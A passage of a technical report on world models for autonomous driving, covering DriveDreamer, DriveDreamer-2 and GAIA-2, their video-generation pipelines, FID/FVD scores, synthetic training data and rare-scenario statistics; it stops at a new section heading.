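# World models in autonomous driving: generating rare scenarios and forecasting 4D occupancy for planning

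## What driving world models are and why rare events matter

A driving world model is a machine-learned model that predicts or generates how a traffic scene develops, usually in response to what the car does. It takes in recent sensor readings, often a second or two of camera video, and a planned manoeuvre, and returns a possible version of the next few seconds. The output may be video, a map seen from above, or a 3D grid marking which parts of the surrounding space will be occupied. Researchers and car-software companies want these models because recordings of real traffic contain very few of the events that matter most for safety, and because a driving system can choose a manoeuvre better if it can compare the likely results of several.

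In symbols, a world model estimates

$$p(s_{t+1} \mid o_{\le t},\ a_t,\ c)$$

which is the probability of each possible next state of the scene, $s_{t+1}$, given the observations up to now, $o_{\le t}$, the car's action $a_t$, and any further conditions $c$, such as the weather or the road layout. The model needs a distribution because a pedestrian at the kerb may step out or may wait, and a model forced to give one answer tends towards a blurred average of the two. To look further ahead, the program feeds the model's prediction back in as if it were an observation and repeats the step. Such a sequence is a rollout, and an error made early in a rollout carries into everything after it.

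The dependence on the action $a_t$ is the demanding part. *World Models* (2026), a survey that ranges well beyond driving, defines a world model as one that captures how the environment changes and how that change depends on what the agent does. The driving literature uses the term more loosely. In *A Survey of World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Feng, Wang and Yang include the action in their verbal definition, but their formula predicts the next scene and the car's next position from past camera images and lidar (laser distance) scans, without the action as an input. They also list as world models several generators that take a map, boxes around road users and a text prompt, but no driving action. Such generators can produce footage, but they offer no direct way to test what would have happened if the car had braked.

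Three other tools are easily confused with a world model. An ordinary video generator produces a plausible clip from a prompt, but nothing ties the clip to a particular steering angle. In a hand-built simulator such as CARLA, programmers write the roads, vehicles and physics, so an action has a definite and repeatable effect, but the other traffic is less realistic. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that the popular simulators move other vehicles by simple rules or by replaying recorded trajectories, and that the rules reproduce aggregate traffic better than the variety of individual drivers. A reconstruction-based simulator rebuilds a recorded scene in 3D and renders it from nearby viewpoints. The result looks like the real street, but somebody must first have recorded the scene,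 and the simulator can show little of places the cameras never covered. A world model learns both appearance and motion from data. This makes it flexible but provides fewer guarantees, since no written rule stops a generated lorry from changing length halfway through a turn.

### The driving system around the model

The ego vehicle is the car that a system drives, tests or simulates. Its driving policy is the whole system that turns sensor input into driving actions, and the planner is the part that chooses the trajectory, meaning the path and its timing. Engineers long built policies from separate modules for detecting objects, predicting their motion and planning. In end-to-end driving, they train one system to go from sensor input to planned trajectory. Much of that training is imitation. In its simplest form, which Rahmani and colleagues describe as behaviour cloning, an optimiser adjusts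 the policy to minimise the average difference between its outputs and what human drivers did in the same recorded situations. This average gives very little weight to situations that appear only once in the recordings and none to those that are missing from them.

This report refers throughout to two representations of the road. A bird's-eye view (BEV) is a grid seen from above, which makes positions and distances easier to handle than in a camera image. An HD map shows lane boundaries, lane dividers and pedestrian crossings in detail. Software can project the map's lines onto the camera image to guide where a video generator draws the road.

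Many of the video models are diffusion models, which generate an image or video by removing noise step by step. Training starts from a real image or clip, usually compressed into a smaller array of numbers $z_0$. The training program adds random noise $\epsilon$, in an amount that depends on a step number $t$, to get $z_t$, and a network $\epsilon_\phi$ has to work out which noise went in. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *DriveDreamer*, write the objective as

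$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\ \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\phi(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2\ \right]$$

where $\phi$ stands for the weights under training and $c$ for the conditions, in their case an HD map, boxes around road users and a text description. To generate something new, the program starts from pure noise and subtracts the network's noise estimate a little at a time until a picture remains. The conditions enter at every step, so the same map with a different text yields the same street in rain or at night.

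### From a racing game to real roads

The modern use of the term owes most to *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which split a game-playing agent into three networks. A vision network compressed each frame into 32 numbers, $z_t$. A memory network, which kept a running summary $h_t$ of the past, learned the distribution $P(z_{t+1} \mid a_t, z_t, h_t)$, an early instance of the formula above. A controller with only 867 parameters then turned $z_t$ and $h_t$ into steering, acceleration and braking. The vision and memory networks learned from 10,000 episodes of random driving in a simple racing game, with no information about the score. The full agent averaged 906 points over 100 trials, above the 900 that counts as solving the game. Without the memory network, it averaged 632 and wobbled off the track on sharp corners. Prediction does not explain the whole gap, because a somewhat larger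 controller reached 788 without any memory.

The racing agent still learned to drive in the real game. For a second game, in which the agent dodges fireballs, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the model's own rollouts and then moved it back to the original game. The conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), reports that a controller can learn tricks that work only because the model is wrong, which is also a problem for anyone who trains or tests a driving policy in a generated world. Adding noise to the model helped prevent this by making its errors harder to exploit.

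The Dreamer family of agents refined the design. *DreamTest* (2026) explains that Dreamer's model carries two kinds of state from step to step, a deterministic summary of the past and a random component. During training, one network infers the random component using the current observation, while another learns to predict it without that observation. Only the predictor runs during a rollout, so the model can continue for many steps without new observations.

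Driving researchers first used world models in simulators. MILE (2022), trained in CARLA, combined a bird's-eye-view world model with imitation of an expert driver. Wang and colleagues considered this reliance on simulation the main limitation of earlier work, and in 2023 two projects moved to real footage. Wayve, a London company that develops end-to-end driving software, built GAIA-1. *A Generative World Model for Autonomous Driving*, by Hu, Russell and colleagues, describes it as generating driving scenarios from video, text and action inputs. The model grew from one billion parameters in June 2023 to nine billion that autumn and was trained on 4,700 hours of driving in London, according to The Decoder's *Wayve's GAIA-1 9B generates synthetic video to train autonomous vehicles*. A transformer predicts the next pieces of a compressed image, much as a language model predicts the next word,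 and a video diffusion model turns those pieces into pixels.

Tsinghua University and the company GigaAI released DriveDreamer within weeks of GAIA-1's technical report. Wayve (2023) called GAIA-1 the first generative world model designed specifically for autonomous driving, and Wang and colleagues called DriveDreamer the first world model derived from real-world driving. The difference in data mattered more to people following the field, because GAIA-1 learned from Wayve's private recordings, while DriveDreamer used a public dataset on which other groups could try to beat it. Russell, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe Wayve's later GAIA-2 as a latent diffusion world model. It generates several camera views at once that are consistent with one another.

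### nuScenes, and two ways to score a plan

The public dataset was nuScenes, a collection of drives in Boston and Singapore. It has 700 training clips and 150 validation clips of about 20 seconds each, less than five hours in total, recorded by six cameras that give a 360-degree view around the car. Most of the camera-based models in Feng and colleagues' comparison were trained on it, alone or with other data, so a large share of the field's published results are based on nuScenes.

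Open-loop evaluation is an easy way to test a planner on recorded clips. A program compares the planned trajectory with the one the human driver took, and the plan has no influence on what happens next. In closed-loop evaluation, the planner drives in a simulator, so its actions change the observations it receives next.

Suppose the human driver passed a parked van with a metre to spare, and the policy's plan drifts half a metre towards the van. An open-loop test records an error of half a metre, the same score it would give for drifting half a metre the other way, towards an empty lane. The next camera frame still comes from the recording, in which the car is a full metre from the van, so the drift has no effect on what the policy sees. DriveDreamer's own planning results were open-loop. In a closed-loop test, the simulated car moves half a metre closer, the next image shows a larger van,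 and the policy either steers back or keeps drifting until it hits the van. This requires camera images from positions the recorded car never occupied, and generating them is one proposed use of world models.

### How rare the rare events are

A long-tail scenario is a situation that is individually rare on the road, though together these situations account for much of the remaining risk. For example, according to Wayve's press release for the launch of GAIA-2, reproduced in Automotive World's *Wayve unveils GAIA-2*, a crash occurs in the United States about once every 535,000 miles, and only 0.064% of crashes involve a collision with a tree. That works out to one tree collision per roughly 836 million miles.

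US data support the crash rate but not Wayve's figure for the share of crashes that involve trees. *Traffic Safety Facts 2023*, the yearly compilation by the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, reports 6,138,359 police-reported crashes over 3.247 trillion vehicle miles, or one per 529,000 miles. In 94,391 of those crashes, the first harmful event was hitting a tree or shrub. That is 1.5% of the total, about 24 times Wayve's share, or one per 34 million miles. In 2022, NHTSA counted 100,425 such collisions, or 1.7% of crashes.

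Wayve's release cites no source for the 0.064%. Someone may have divided deaths by crashes. Applied to 2023, the percentage would mean about 3,900 cases. *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute that US car insurers fund, reports that 3,456 people died in crashes with trees in 2024. The figures match only roughly, and this explanation is a guess.

The corrected figure weakens the example, but the argument still holds. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi operator, reports driving more than 4 million miles a week. The table uses NHTSA's 2023 counts to show how long a fleet with that mileage would take, on average, to encounter one event of each kind if they occurred at the national rate.

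| Event | US crashes in 2023 | Miles per event | Wait at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any police-reported crash | 6,138,359 | 529,000 | about a day |
| Collision with a tree or shrub | 94,391 | 34 million | 9 weeks |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 69,041 | 47 million | 12 weeks |
| Collision with a bridge | 12,322 | 263 million | 15 months |
| Fatal collision with a tree or shrub | 2,535 | 1.28 billion | 6 years |
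| Collision with a train | 1,080 | 3.0 billion | 14 years |

Research datasets are much smaller than this. Even at a steady 60 mph, the nuScenes clips would cover fewer than 300 miles. GAIA-1's 4,700 hours of driving would cover 141,000 miles at 30 mph, about a quarter of the average distance between two crashes of any kind. Uncommon crashes are also disproportionately deadly. In 2023, collisions with pedestrians made up 1.1% of US crashes but 18% of fatal crashes.

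Crash categories, however, only approximate what a developer needs. A car hits a tree after something else has gone wrong, and IIHS lists alcohol, speeding, falling asleep, inattention and poor visibility among the causes of running off the road. Several of these do not apply to a computer, which will have failures of its own that no national table counts. Developers need data on the few seconds before a collision, including the times when nothing was hit. Near misses are more common than crashes, but it would be wrong to stage the worst of them on a public street. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* reports that Wayve built its GAIA models because some situations are too rare or too dangerous to record, even with hundreds of petabytes of recordings. These include near-collisions, sudden cut-ins and pedestrians who behave unpredictably.

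### Three uses

World models have three uses in driving research. As scenario generators, they produce footage of rare situations, which developers can add to the training data for a driving policy or for object-detection software. As forecasters, they run as part of the car's driving system. The planner proposes several trajectories, the model predicts what the surroundings will look like under each, and the planner picks the one with the best predicted outcome. Many of these models predict occupied space instead of images, because the planner does not need a picture. As test environments, they generate a world in which testers run a finished policy and count its failures.

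These roles have different requirements, so success in one is weak evidence of success in another. A generated clip can be useful for training even if no one knows how the scene would have unfolded had the car swerved. A forecaster has to predict that outcome while the car is moving. *DreamTest* also distinguishes learning a policy inside a model from testing one there. A test has to start from a configuration the tester specifies and correctly determine whether the agent would fail. An error in the model then leads to a false alarm or, worse, a missed failure.

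## How DriveDreamer-2 turns a sentence into driving video

DriveDreamer could redraw a street in rain or at night, but it needed the lane lines and the positions of the road users as input, and in practice these came from recorded drives. A developer who wanted footage of a car cutting in needed a recording of a cut-in. In *DriveDreamer-2*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to replace the recording with a typed request. Their group, at GigaAI and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, overlaps with the one that developed DriveDreamer.

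One DriveDreamer-2 prompt is "on a rainy day, there is a car cut in". The system turns it into video in four steps. First, a language model writes a short program that computes where each car goes. Next, an image generator draws a map of a road that fits those movements. The system then uses ordinary geometry to project the cars and lane lines into the views of six cameras. Finally, a video generator fills in the scene over these outlines.

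### The model it builds on

The framework for the video step comes from DriveDreamer. Wang and colleagues had started from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a public text-to-image model, frozen its weights and trained new layers around it. The HD map's projected lines entered as extra image channels, stacked on the noisy picture. Boxes around road users took a more roundabout route. The program encoded each box's corners and category as a list of numbers, $H^p$, and a new layer blended these into the picture features $v$:

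$$v \leftarrow v + \tanh(\eta)\cdot \mathrm{TS}\big(\mathcal{F}_s([v, H^p])\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}_s$ is self-attention, which updates each element of a list using all the others. $\mathrm{TS}$ keeps only the part of the result that corresponds to the picture, and the learned number $\eta$ controls how strongly the boxes influence the output.

Training began with single images and moved on to clips of 32 frames. A second stage added ActionFormer, a network that predicted the layout of each later frame from the layout of the first frame and a sequence of ego-vehicle speeds and headings. A left turn and a right turn from the same first frame therefore gave different videos.

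Wang and colleagues also used DriveDreamer's internal features to predict the ego vehicle's path over the next three seconds. The average error in their open-loop test was 0.29 metres, the same as for AD-MLP, a small network that used no camera images and relied on information about the car's own motion. DriveDreamer had a lower collision rate, at 0.15% against 0.19%. The visual features may therefore have helped with avoiding other road users, but they did not measurably improve how closely the predictions matched the human driver's path.

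### From the sentence to trajectories

For DriveDreamer-2, Zhao and colleagues wrote a library of 18 Python functions. Some steer a vehicle, hold its speed constant, accelerate it or brake it. Others set a pedestrian's direction and walking speed, and the rest handle tasks such as saving the result. They then wrote example requests by hand, each with a matching script, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, on these pairs. The examples include overtaking, U-turns and following another car, as well as less common events such as a pedestrian suddenly crossing.

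The program inserts the user's request into a template that describes the available functions, and the language model returns a script. For the cut-in, the script first calls `agent.cut_in()` to compute the other car's path, then `agent.forward()` to compute the ego vehicle's, and then a function that saves both as arrays of positions.

The code of `cut_in()`, which Zhao and colleagues include in their supplement, shows how much of the event comes from the function and how little from the language model. The function picks a random starting point to the left or right of the ego vehicle's lane and a random speed $v$. It then moves the car forward in short time steps $\Delta t$, with heading $\theta$:

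$$x_t = x_{t-1} + v\cos\theta\,\Delta t, \qquad y_t = y_{t-1} + v\sin\theta\,\Delta t$$

The function turns the car up to 20 degrees towards the target lane until the car has covered half the sideways distance. It then gradually straightens the car and lets it drive on near the middle of the lane. Small random changes to speed and heading at each step make every run a little different. If the script also supplies another vehicle's path, the function steers the car to avoid a collision. If the script supplies that vehicle's speeds, the function keeps the cutting-in car slightly faster so that it gets in front.

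This division of labour has an obvious advantage. GPT-3.5 only has to choose functions and put them in order, which is much easier than writing out plausible coordinates, and the resulting paths are smooth because a few lines of simple geometry produced them. The cost is that the library limits what can happen. A request for a mattress falling off a lorry has no function to call, unless somebody writes one. (Zhao and colleagues do say that users can extend the library.)

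The collision check is a more awkward limit, because a function that steers away from other cars will tend to produce safe cut-ins instead of near misses. In the order that Zhao and colleagues describe, `cut_in()` runs before the ego vehicle has a path, so the check may have no ego path to test against. The gap between the cars would then depend on the random starting point and on `forward()`. Either way, the user's sentence does not control how close the cars come. "A car cuts in" could mean twenty metres ahead or two, which are different tests for a planner.

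### A road that fits the traffic

DriveDreamer-2 starts with the cars' paths and generates a road that fits them, whereas traffic simulators usually start with a map and add cars to it.

Zhao and colleagues generate the HD map from an image of the trajectories, a bird's-eye view with a different colour for each kind of road user. The map is also an image, covering the same area, with a separate channel for each of its three kinds of marking. The generator is Stable Diffusion 2.1 with a ControlNet, an add-on network that feeds a spatial guide into an existing image generator. They trained it on pairs of trajectories and maps from nuScenes for 55,000 steps at 512 by 512 pixels, with the same noise-prediction objective as DriveDreamer. Because generation starts from random noise, one set of trajectories can yield many maps. The cut-in might take place on a straight road in one and just before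 a junction in another.

The generator learns regularities of road layout from the data, for instance that lane boundaries lie outside lane dividers and that crossings tend to be at junctions, but no rule enforces a legal layout. The published examples follow these regularities, but Zhao and colleagues do not report how often a map breaks them.

Unusual behaviour is a harder case. Suppose the script has a pedestrian cross the road in the middle of a block. If most people who cross in the training recordings use a crossing, the most likely map for this trajectory includes a crossing where the pedestrian walks. If the generator produced that map, the rare event would be lost before the video stage began. Nobody has reported that DriveDreamer-2 does this, but it is a risk whenever a model trained on ordinary traffic has to fill in the surroundings of an unusual event.

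### Six cameras in one wide picture

The generated map is an image, so the program thins its coloured bands to lines, then calculates where each line would appear in each camera. For each road user, it places a 3D box along the trajectory, sized according to the category, and projects the box into the camera views. DriveDreamer-2 draws these boxes as images, so it does not need DriveDreamer's special layer for box embeddings. The rain is added at this stage, through the text prompt that conditions the video generator.

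That generator is Stable Video Diffusion, a public model that produces short clips. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned all of its weights for 200,000 steps on eight-frame clips with six views, each 256 by 448 pixels.

Six views create a consistency problem. A silver car that leaves the right edge of the front camera's image has to enter the front-right image as the same silver car. DriveDreamer handled this with attention layers between neighbouring views, and Zhao and colleagues found that vehicles and street backgrounds still failed to match. Drive-WM, another multi-camera world model, generates some views first and conditions the rest on them. This follows the chain rule for the $K$ views $x_1,\dots,x_K$:

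$$p(x_1,\dots,x_K) = p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1)\cdots p(x_K \mid x_1,\dots,x_{K-1})$$

It improves the match between views but takes several generation passes.

The unified multi-view model in DriveDreamer-2 places the camera views side by side in the order front left, front, front right, back right, back, back left, and treats the strip as a single video $x'$, which is 2,688 pixels wide at this resolution. The layers that keep an ordinary image coherent then also keep adjacent views consistent with each other, with no extra parameters. The back-left and front-left cameras are next to each other on the car but at opposite ends of the strip, so consistency between their views depends on longer-range connections in the network.

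Zhao and colleagues then split the strip with a mask $m$, which is 1 where a picture is supplied and 0 where the model has to generate one:

$$p(x') = p(x'\cdot m)\;p\big(x'\cdot(1-m) \mid x'\cdot m\big)$$

This is the product rule of probability and holds for any mask, so the equation alone adds no knowledge about traffic. Its use is to show that three tasks are really one task with different masks:

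- If $m$ is 1 for the first frame of all six views, the model predicts the frames that follow.
- If $m$ is 1 for the front camera throughout, the model fills in the other five cameras.
- If $m$ is 0 everywhere, the first factor drops out, and the model generates the whole strip from the layout and the text.

The typed cut-in needs the last of these, since no picture of the scene exists. It yields eight frames, or two seconds at the four frames per second that Zhao and colleagues used for evaluation. To make a longer video, the program uses the last frame of each clip as the supplied first frame of the next. The rainy cut-in in the supplement has 29 frames, consistent with four clips that overlap by one frame, and would last about seven seconds at the same rate. The long video is a rollout, so flaws in one clip carry over into the next.

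| | DriveDreamer | DriveDreamer-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layout of future frames | Recorded, or predicted from the ego vehicle's actions | Recorded, or written as a script with a generated map |
| Boxes around road users | Encoded as numbers | Drawn into the image |
| Link between cameras | Attention between neighbouring views | One wide image |
| Base model | Stable Diffusion 1.4, frozen | Stable Video Diffusion, fully fine-tuned |
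| Frames per training clip | 32 | 8 |

DriveDreamer-2's prompt-to-video pipeline has no counterpart to the original DriveDreamer's ActionFormer. In one example, a pedestrian crosses at night and the ego car brakes, but the script fixes both movements before video generation begins. Letting a policy's actions steer the video as it unfolds requires interactive generation.

### What FID and FVD measure

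Zhao and colleagues scored the video with two standard measures. For the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), an image-recognition network converts every real and every generated frame into a list of features. A program computes the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ of the features for the real set ($r$) and the generated set ($g$), and compares them:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\Big)$$

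A score of zero means the two sets have the same mean and covariance, and lower scores are better. The Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) applies the same formula to features that a video network computes from whole clips, so flicker and unnatural motion also affect the score.

Both measures compare whole collections, so a single clip in which the cutting-in car appears a metre away from its box, or passes through a bollard, hardly changes the average. Neither checks whether the scene matches the request. They also tend to give ordinary scenes better scores than rare ones, because the reference set is ordinary nuScenes traffic. A generator that made only flawless cut-ins in heavy rain would score worse than one that made quiet streets.

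The same research group later ran into some of these problems in *DriveDreamer4D* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2024), which used FID to judge images rendered along new paths through recorded scenes. When only the vehicle's speed changed, the images looked so much like the originals that FID could not separate good methods from bad ones, so the researchers reported it only for lane changes. As a direct check, they also ran a vehicle detector on the generated images and measured how well the detected boxes overlapped with the places where the vehicles should be. DriveDreamer-2's evaluation has no such check.

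These are its scores on the 150 nuScenes validation clips:

| Pictures supplied | Model | FID | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | DriveDreamer | 26.8 | 353.2 |
| None | DriveDreamer-2 | 25.0 | 105.1 |
| Three views (generated) | Drive-WM | 15.8 | 122.7 |
| Front view | DriveDreamer-2 | 18.4 | 74.9 |
| First frame, all views | DriveDreamer | 14.9 | 340.8 |
| First frame, all views | DriveDreamer-2 | 11.2 | 55.7 |

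(For the front-view setting, the running text of the DriveDreamer-2 paper gives 17.2 and 94.6. Those figures also appear in its ablation, for a different configuration, so this looks like a copying error.)

DriveDreamer-2's headline scores, an FID of 11.2 and an FVD of 55.7, come from the easiest setting, in which the model receives a real frame from the clip it has to imitate. The prompt-to-video pipeline starts without a real frame, so the scores for that setting, 25.0 and 105.1, are more relevant to the rainy cut-in. There, single frames are barely better than DriveDreamer's, but FVD is 70% lower, so nearly all of the improvement is in how the scene moves. These scores cover only the video stage, and the only evidence that the script and map stages work is example videos.

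An ablation, in which the researchers swap components one at a time, shows where the improvement came from. With a first frame supplied, moving from DriveDreamer to a version with Stable Video Diffusion and the old attention between views cut FVD from 340.8 to 94.6 but raised FID from 14.9 to 17.2. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the added attention layers disturbed what the video model had learned about single images. Replacing those layers with the wide strip lowered FID to 11.2 and FVD to 55.7. About 86% of the total drop in FVD came with the switch to a base model that had already learned motion from video, while the multi-view design accounts for the rest and for all of the improvement in FID. The first comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the base model, because DriveDreamer also differed in other ways, such as its frozen weights.

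### Better training data, by a point or two

In a more practical test, to see whether the generated videos help with training, Zhao and colleagues trained StreamPETR, a camera-based system that finds and tracks objects in 3D, on real nuScenes clips alone and then on real and generated clips together.

| Training data | Detection mAP | Detection NDS | Tracking AMOTA | Identity switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
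| Real only | 31.7 | 43.5 | 28.9 | 687 |
| Real and generated, first frame supplied | 32.6 | 45.2 | 31.2 | 542 |
| Real and generated, no picture supplied | 32.9 | 45.4 | 31.3 | 593 |

Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well a detector finds objects without false alarms. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) combines mAP with errors in position, size, heading and speed. AMOTA measures tracking accuracy, and an identity switch occurs when the tracker mistakes one car for another.

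Videos generated without a real first frame had much worse FID and FVD, but were slightly more useful as training data when measured by mAP, NDS and AMOTA. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to diversity, since the model gives cars and buildings new colours and styles when it has no real frame to copy. The first-frame videos led to better results on identity switches and speed estimates, which fits the idea that models learn tracking from steady footage and recognition from varied footage. However, the differences between the two generated sets are small, and there are no repeated runs to show how much of them is noise.

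DriveDreamer had produced similar gains. Adding 4,000 generated samples raised the mAP of two detectors, FCOS3D from 30.2 to 30.9 and BEVFusion from 32.8 to 35.8.

*Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (Zeng, Wu et al., 2025) argues that such comparisons are often unfair. Many groups train a detector first on generated data and then on real data, so it trains for twice as long as the baseline that uses only real data. When Zeng and colleagues doubled the baseline's training, its mAP rose from 34.5 to 38.4 without synthetic data. Two earlier generators, Panacea and SubjectDrive, reached 37.1 and 38.1 at the same training length, so their synthetic data gave no improvement over real data alone.

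Longer training may explain DriveDreamer-2's gains, but this is uncertain. Zeng and colleagues did not include DriveDreamer-2 in their comparison, and Zhao and colleagues write that they combined real and generated videos but don't give the number of training passes for each run. The comparison lists DriveDreamer at 35.8, but that is the BEVFusion figure from Wang and colleagues' own test, where the real-only baseline was 32.8, so it is little help in judging how DriveDreamer would have fared against the 38.4. Still, longer training added 3.9 points, more than three times the 1.2 points that DriveDreamer-2 added, so a modest mismatch in training length could account for the whole effect.

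### Did anyone test the rare events?

DriveDreamer-2 can generate videos of uncommon events, such as a car cutting in, which should help train driving systems, but the training experiment did not test this. Zhao and colleagues generated the extra videos from the layouts of the nuScenes training set, so every clip repeated the movements of a recorded one with a different appearance. They did not use GPT-3.5 to write the scenarios or the map generator to draw the roads. The enlarged dataset therefore contained no new cut-in maneuvers.

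The scores are also averages over ordinary validation traffic, so a detector could gain a point of mAP by getting better at parked cars without getting better at spotting a pedestrian who steps out at night. StreamPETR only locates objects, and Zhao and colleagues did not train or test a planner, so the experiment doesn't show whether a car would brake sooner.

Zeng and colleagues concluded that repeating recorded layouts does not improve detection, but putting new objects into recorded scenes does. They inserted 3D models of vehicles and other objects into real clips and used a generator to blend them in. Adding 420 such samples to 28,130 real ones raised mAP from 34.5 to 36.1 at the normal training length. When detectors with and without the added samples trained for twice as long, the gain was smaller, from 38.4 to 38.7. At a higher resolution, also with doubled training, the samples raised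 mAP from 42.2 to 43.6.

This is mildly encouraging for DriveDreamer-2, because its script stage can produce new layouts and the training experiment left that stage out. The missing test is to add several hundred cut-ins generated from text to the training data, train the baseline for just as long, and compare the two systems on real recorded cut-ins that neither has seen. A gain there would support the claim about rare events, which a gain in average mAP can't do.

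### Later models in the same line

DriveDreamer-2 dates from March 2024, and its scores no longer represent what video generators can do. *UniDriveDreamer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an FID of 2.81 and an FVD of 11.44 on nuScenes, with clips of 17 frames at 432 by 768 pixels. Its model generates camera video and lidar scans together, using a transformer that processes both at once so that a car has the same position in the images and in the laser points. The benefit for detection clearly did not grow in proportion to the fivefold drop in FVD. Adding the generated data raised BEVFusion's mAP from 66.38 to 67.18, a gain of 0.8 points, compared with 1.2 points for DriveDreamer-2. The comparison is loose because BEVFusion is a different detector and was far stronger to begin with.

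DriveDreamer4D, from October 2024, uses generated video for a different purpose, as training data for a reconstruction-based simulator. It starts from a real scene in Waymo's public dataset and alters only the ego vehicle's path, for example into a lane change. A program checks that the new path stays on the road and keeps a minimum distance from other road users. The video model then generates what the camera would have recorded along that path. Zhao and colleagues use both the real and the generated footage to train a 4D Gaussian splatting model, which represents the scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs that move over time. A renderer can draw this cloud from any viewpoint.

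Without the generated footage, reconstructions often went wrong as soon as the ego vehicle left its recorded lane, and other cars sometimes slid sideways in step with the camera. In tests on eight busy scenes, adding the footage raised the overlap between detected and correct vehicle positions (1 is a perfect match) from 0.349 to 0.428 for one reconstruction method and from 0.331 to 0.475 for another. These are clear improvements, but the results are still far from accurate. The approach is also less flexible than DriveDreamer-2, since the street and the surrounding traffic have to come from a recording.

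The DriveDreamer line has since returned to choosing actions as well as generating video. *DriveDreamer-Policy* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to produce a depth map, a short video of the future and a trajectory for the ego vehicle. A language model processes the camera images and the instruction, and its output guides three smaller generators. The trajectory generator can run alone, so a moving car doesn't have to wait for video to be rendered. On NAVSIM, a planning benchmark built from real driving logs, learning to generate depth and video raised the planning score from 88.0 to 89.2 out of 100.

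## Ways of generating rare scenarios and checking that they are plausible

A "rare" situation can be one that is seldom met on the road, scarce in the training data, or hard for a particular driving policy, and these meanings are easy to confuse. DriveDreamer-2 gives a car cutting in as an example of an uncommon event, although cut-ins are common on busy motorways.

Let $p_{\text{road}}(s)$ be how often situation $s$ occurs per mile, and $f_\pi(s)$ the probability that policy $\pi$ fails when it does. The policy's expected failures per mile are then

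$$R(\pi) = \sum_s p_{\text{road}}(s)\, f_\pi(s)$$

Situations that are rare on the road have a small $p_{\text{road}}$, and hard ones have a large $f_\pi$. Scarcity in the training data isn't a term in the sum, but it affects the result because a policy tends to fail in situations where it had few training examples. It also affects the generator, which will render a situation poorly if it was trained on very few examples of it.

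The danger of a cut-in depends largely on the gap between the cars. If a car travelling 5 m/s slower than the ego vehicle pulls in at distance $d$ ahead of it, the ego vehicle must brake at a rate of at least $(\Delta v)^2/2d$ to avoid a collision, where $\Delta v$ is the difference in speed. At 20 metres that is 0.6 m/s², which passengers hardly notice. At 2 metres it is 6.3 m/s², which is emergency braking, even if the policy reacts instantly. A dataset can therefore contain thousands of cut-ins but none close enough to require an emergency stop.

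Flooded streets are rare in most cities, although in some they recur every storm season. Few recordings show them, and they are hard for a policy to handle because shallow and deep water can look the same from above. An elephant is almost never on an American road and is probably missing from most driving data, but it may be easy to handle because it is a large, slow obstacle and braking is the right response. Elephants contribute almost nothing to $R(\pi)$, so the better reason to test with one is to see how the policy handles large objects that are missing from its training data.

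Mattresses on car roofs are fairly common but scarce in labelled data. An object detector may treat a mattress as part of the car, which is harmless until a strap breaks. The difficult event is the mattress falling, which a clip of it sitting on the roof doesn't show.

### Specifying the layout

The most direct way to get a rare scene is to tell the generator where everything is. DriveDreamer-2 takes the positions from a script. Wayve's GAIA-2 accepts them directly, along with a longer list of conditions, which Russell and colleagues feed into a transformer with 8.4 billion parameters:

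- the ego vehicle's speed and the curvature of its path (one divided by the turning radius);
- 3D boxes around other road users, with position, heading, size and category;
- labels for country, weather, time of day, speed limit, lanes, crossings, traffic lights and type of junction;
- the geometry of up to five cameras, and the time of each frame;
- a CLIP embedding and a "scenario embedding", both of which summarise a scene as a list of numbers.

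CLIP is a public network that maps pictures and sentences into the same space. GAIA-2 was trained with CLIP embeddings of video frames, so a user can supply the embedding of a typed sentence instead. The scenario embedding comes from an internal Wayve model that encodes the ego vehicle's action, the road layout and the surrounding traffic.

Curvatures on real roads differ by a factor of a thousand, so the program compresses them before the network sees them:

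$$\mathrm{symlog}(y)=\mathrm{sign}(y)\,\frac{\log(1+s|y|)}{\log(1+s|y_{\max}|)}$$

For curvature, $s$ is 1,000 and the maximum is 0.1 per metre. A motorway bend with a radius of one kilometre has a curvature of 0.001 per metre. Dividing by the maximum would give 0.01, which is hard to tell from a straight road, whereas the formula gives 0.15.

GAIA-2 learns by flow matching, a close relative of the noise prediction in DriveDreamer. The training program blends compressed video $x$ with noise $\epsilon$ in a random proportion $\tau$, giving $\tau x + (1-\tau)\epsilon$, and the network learns to predict the difference $x-\epsilon$, which points from the noise towards the video. The program also leaves a random number of the first frames clean. If it leaves none, the model learns to generate video from scratch, and otherwise it learns to continue a recording. In a further task, inpainting, the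 model regenerates one region of a video and keeps the rest. The program also hides each feature of a box 30% of the time, so a user can specify where a car should appear in the image without specifying its heading.

All this gives more control over where things are than over how they behave. GAIA-2 receives boxes without identities, so it has to infer whether boxes in successive frames belong to the same car. Boxes that a user fixes in advance also don't react to the ego vehicle. If it brakes, the cutting-in car still follows its preset path.

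Objects outside the list of categories need some other kind of input, though the lists can be broad. The Nvidia dataset released with *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2025) has labels for animals and protruding objects, so an elephant or an overhanging mattress could have a bounding box. But the box doesn't record the mattress's weight or how tightly it is strapped down, which determine whether it slides off.

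### Editing a recorded drive

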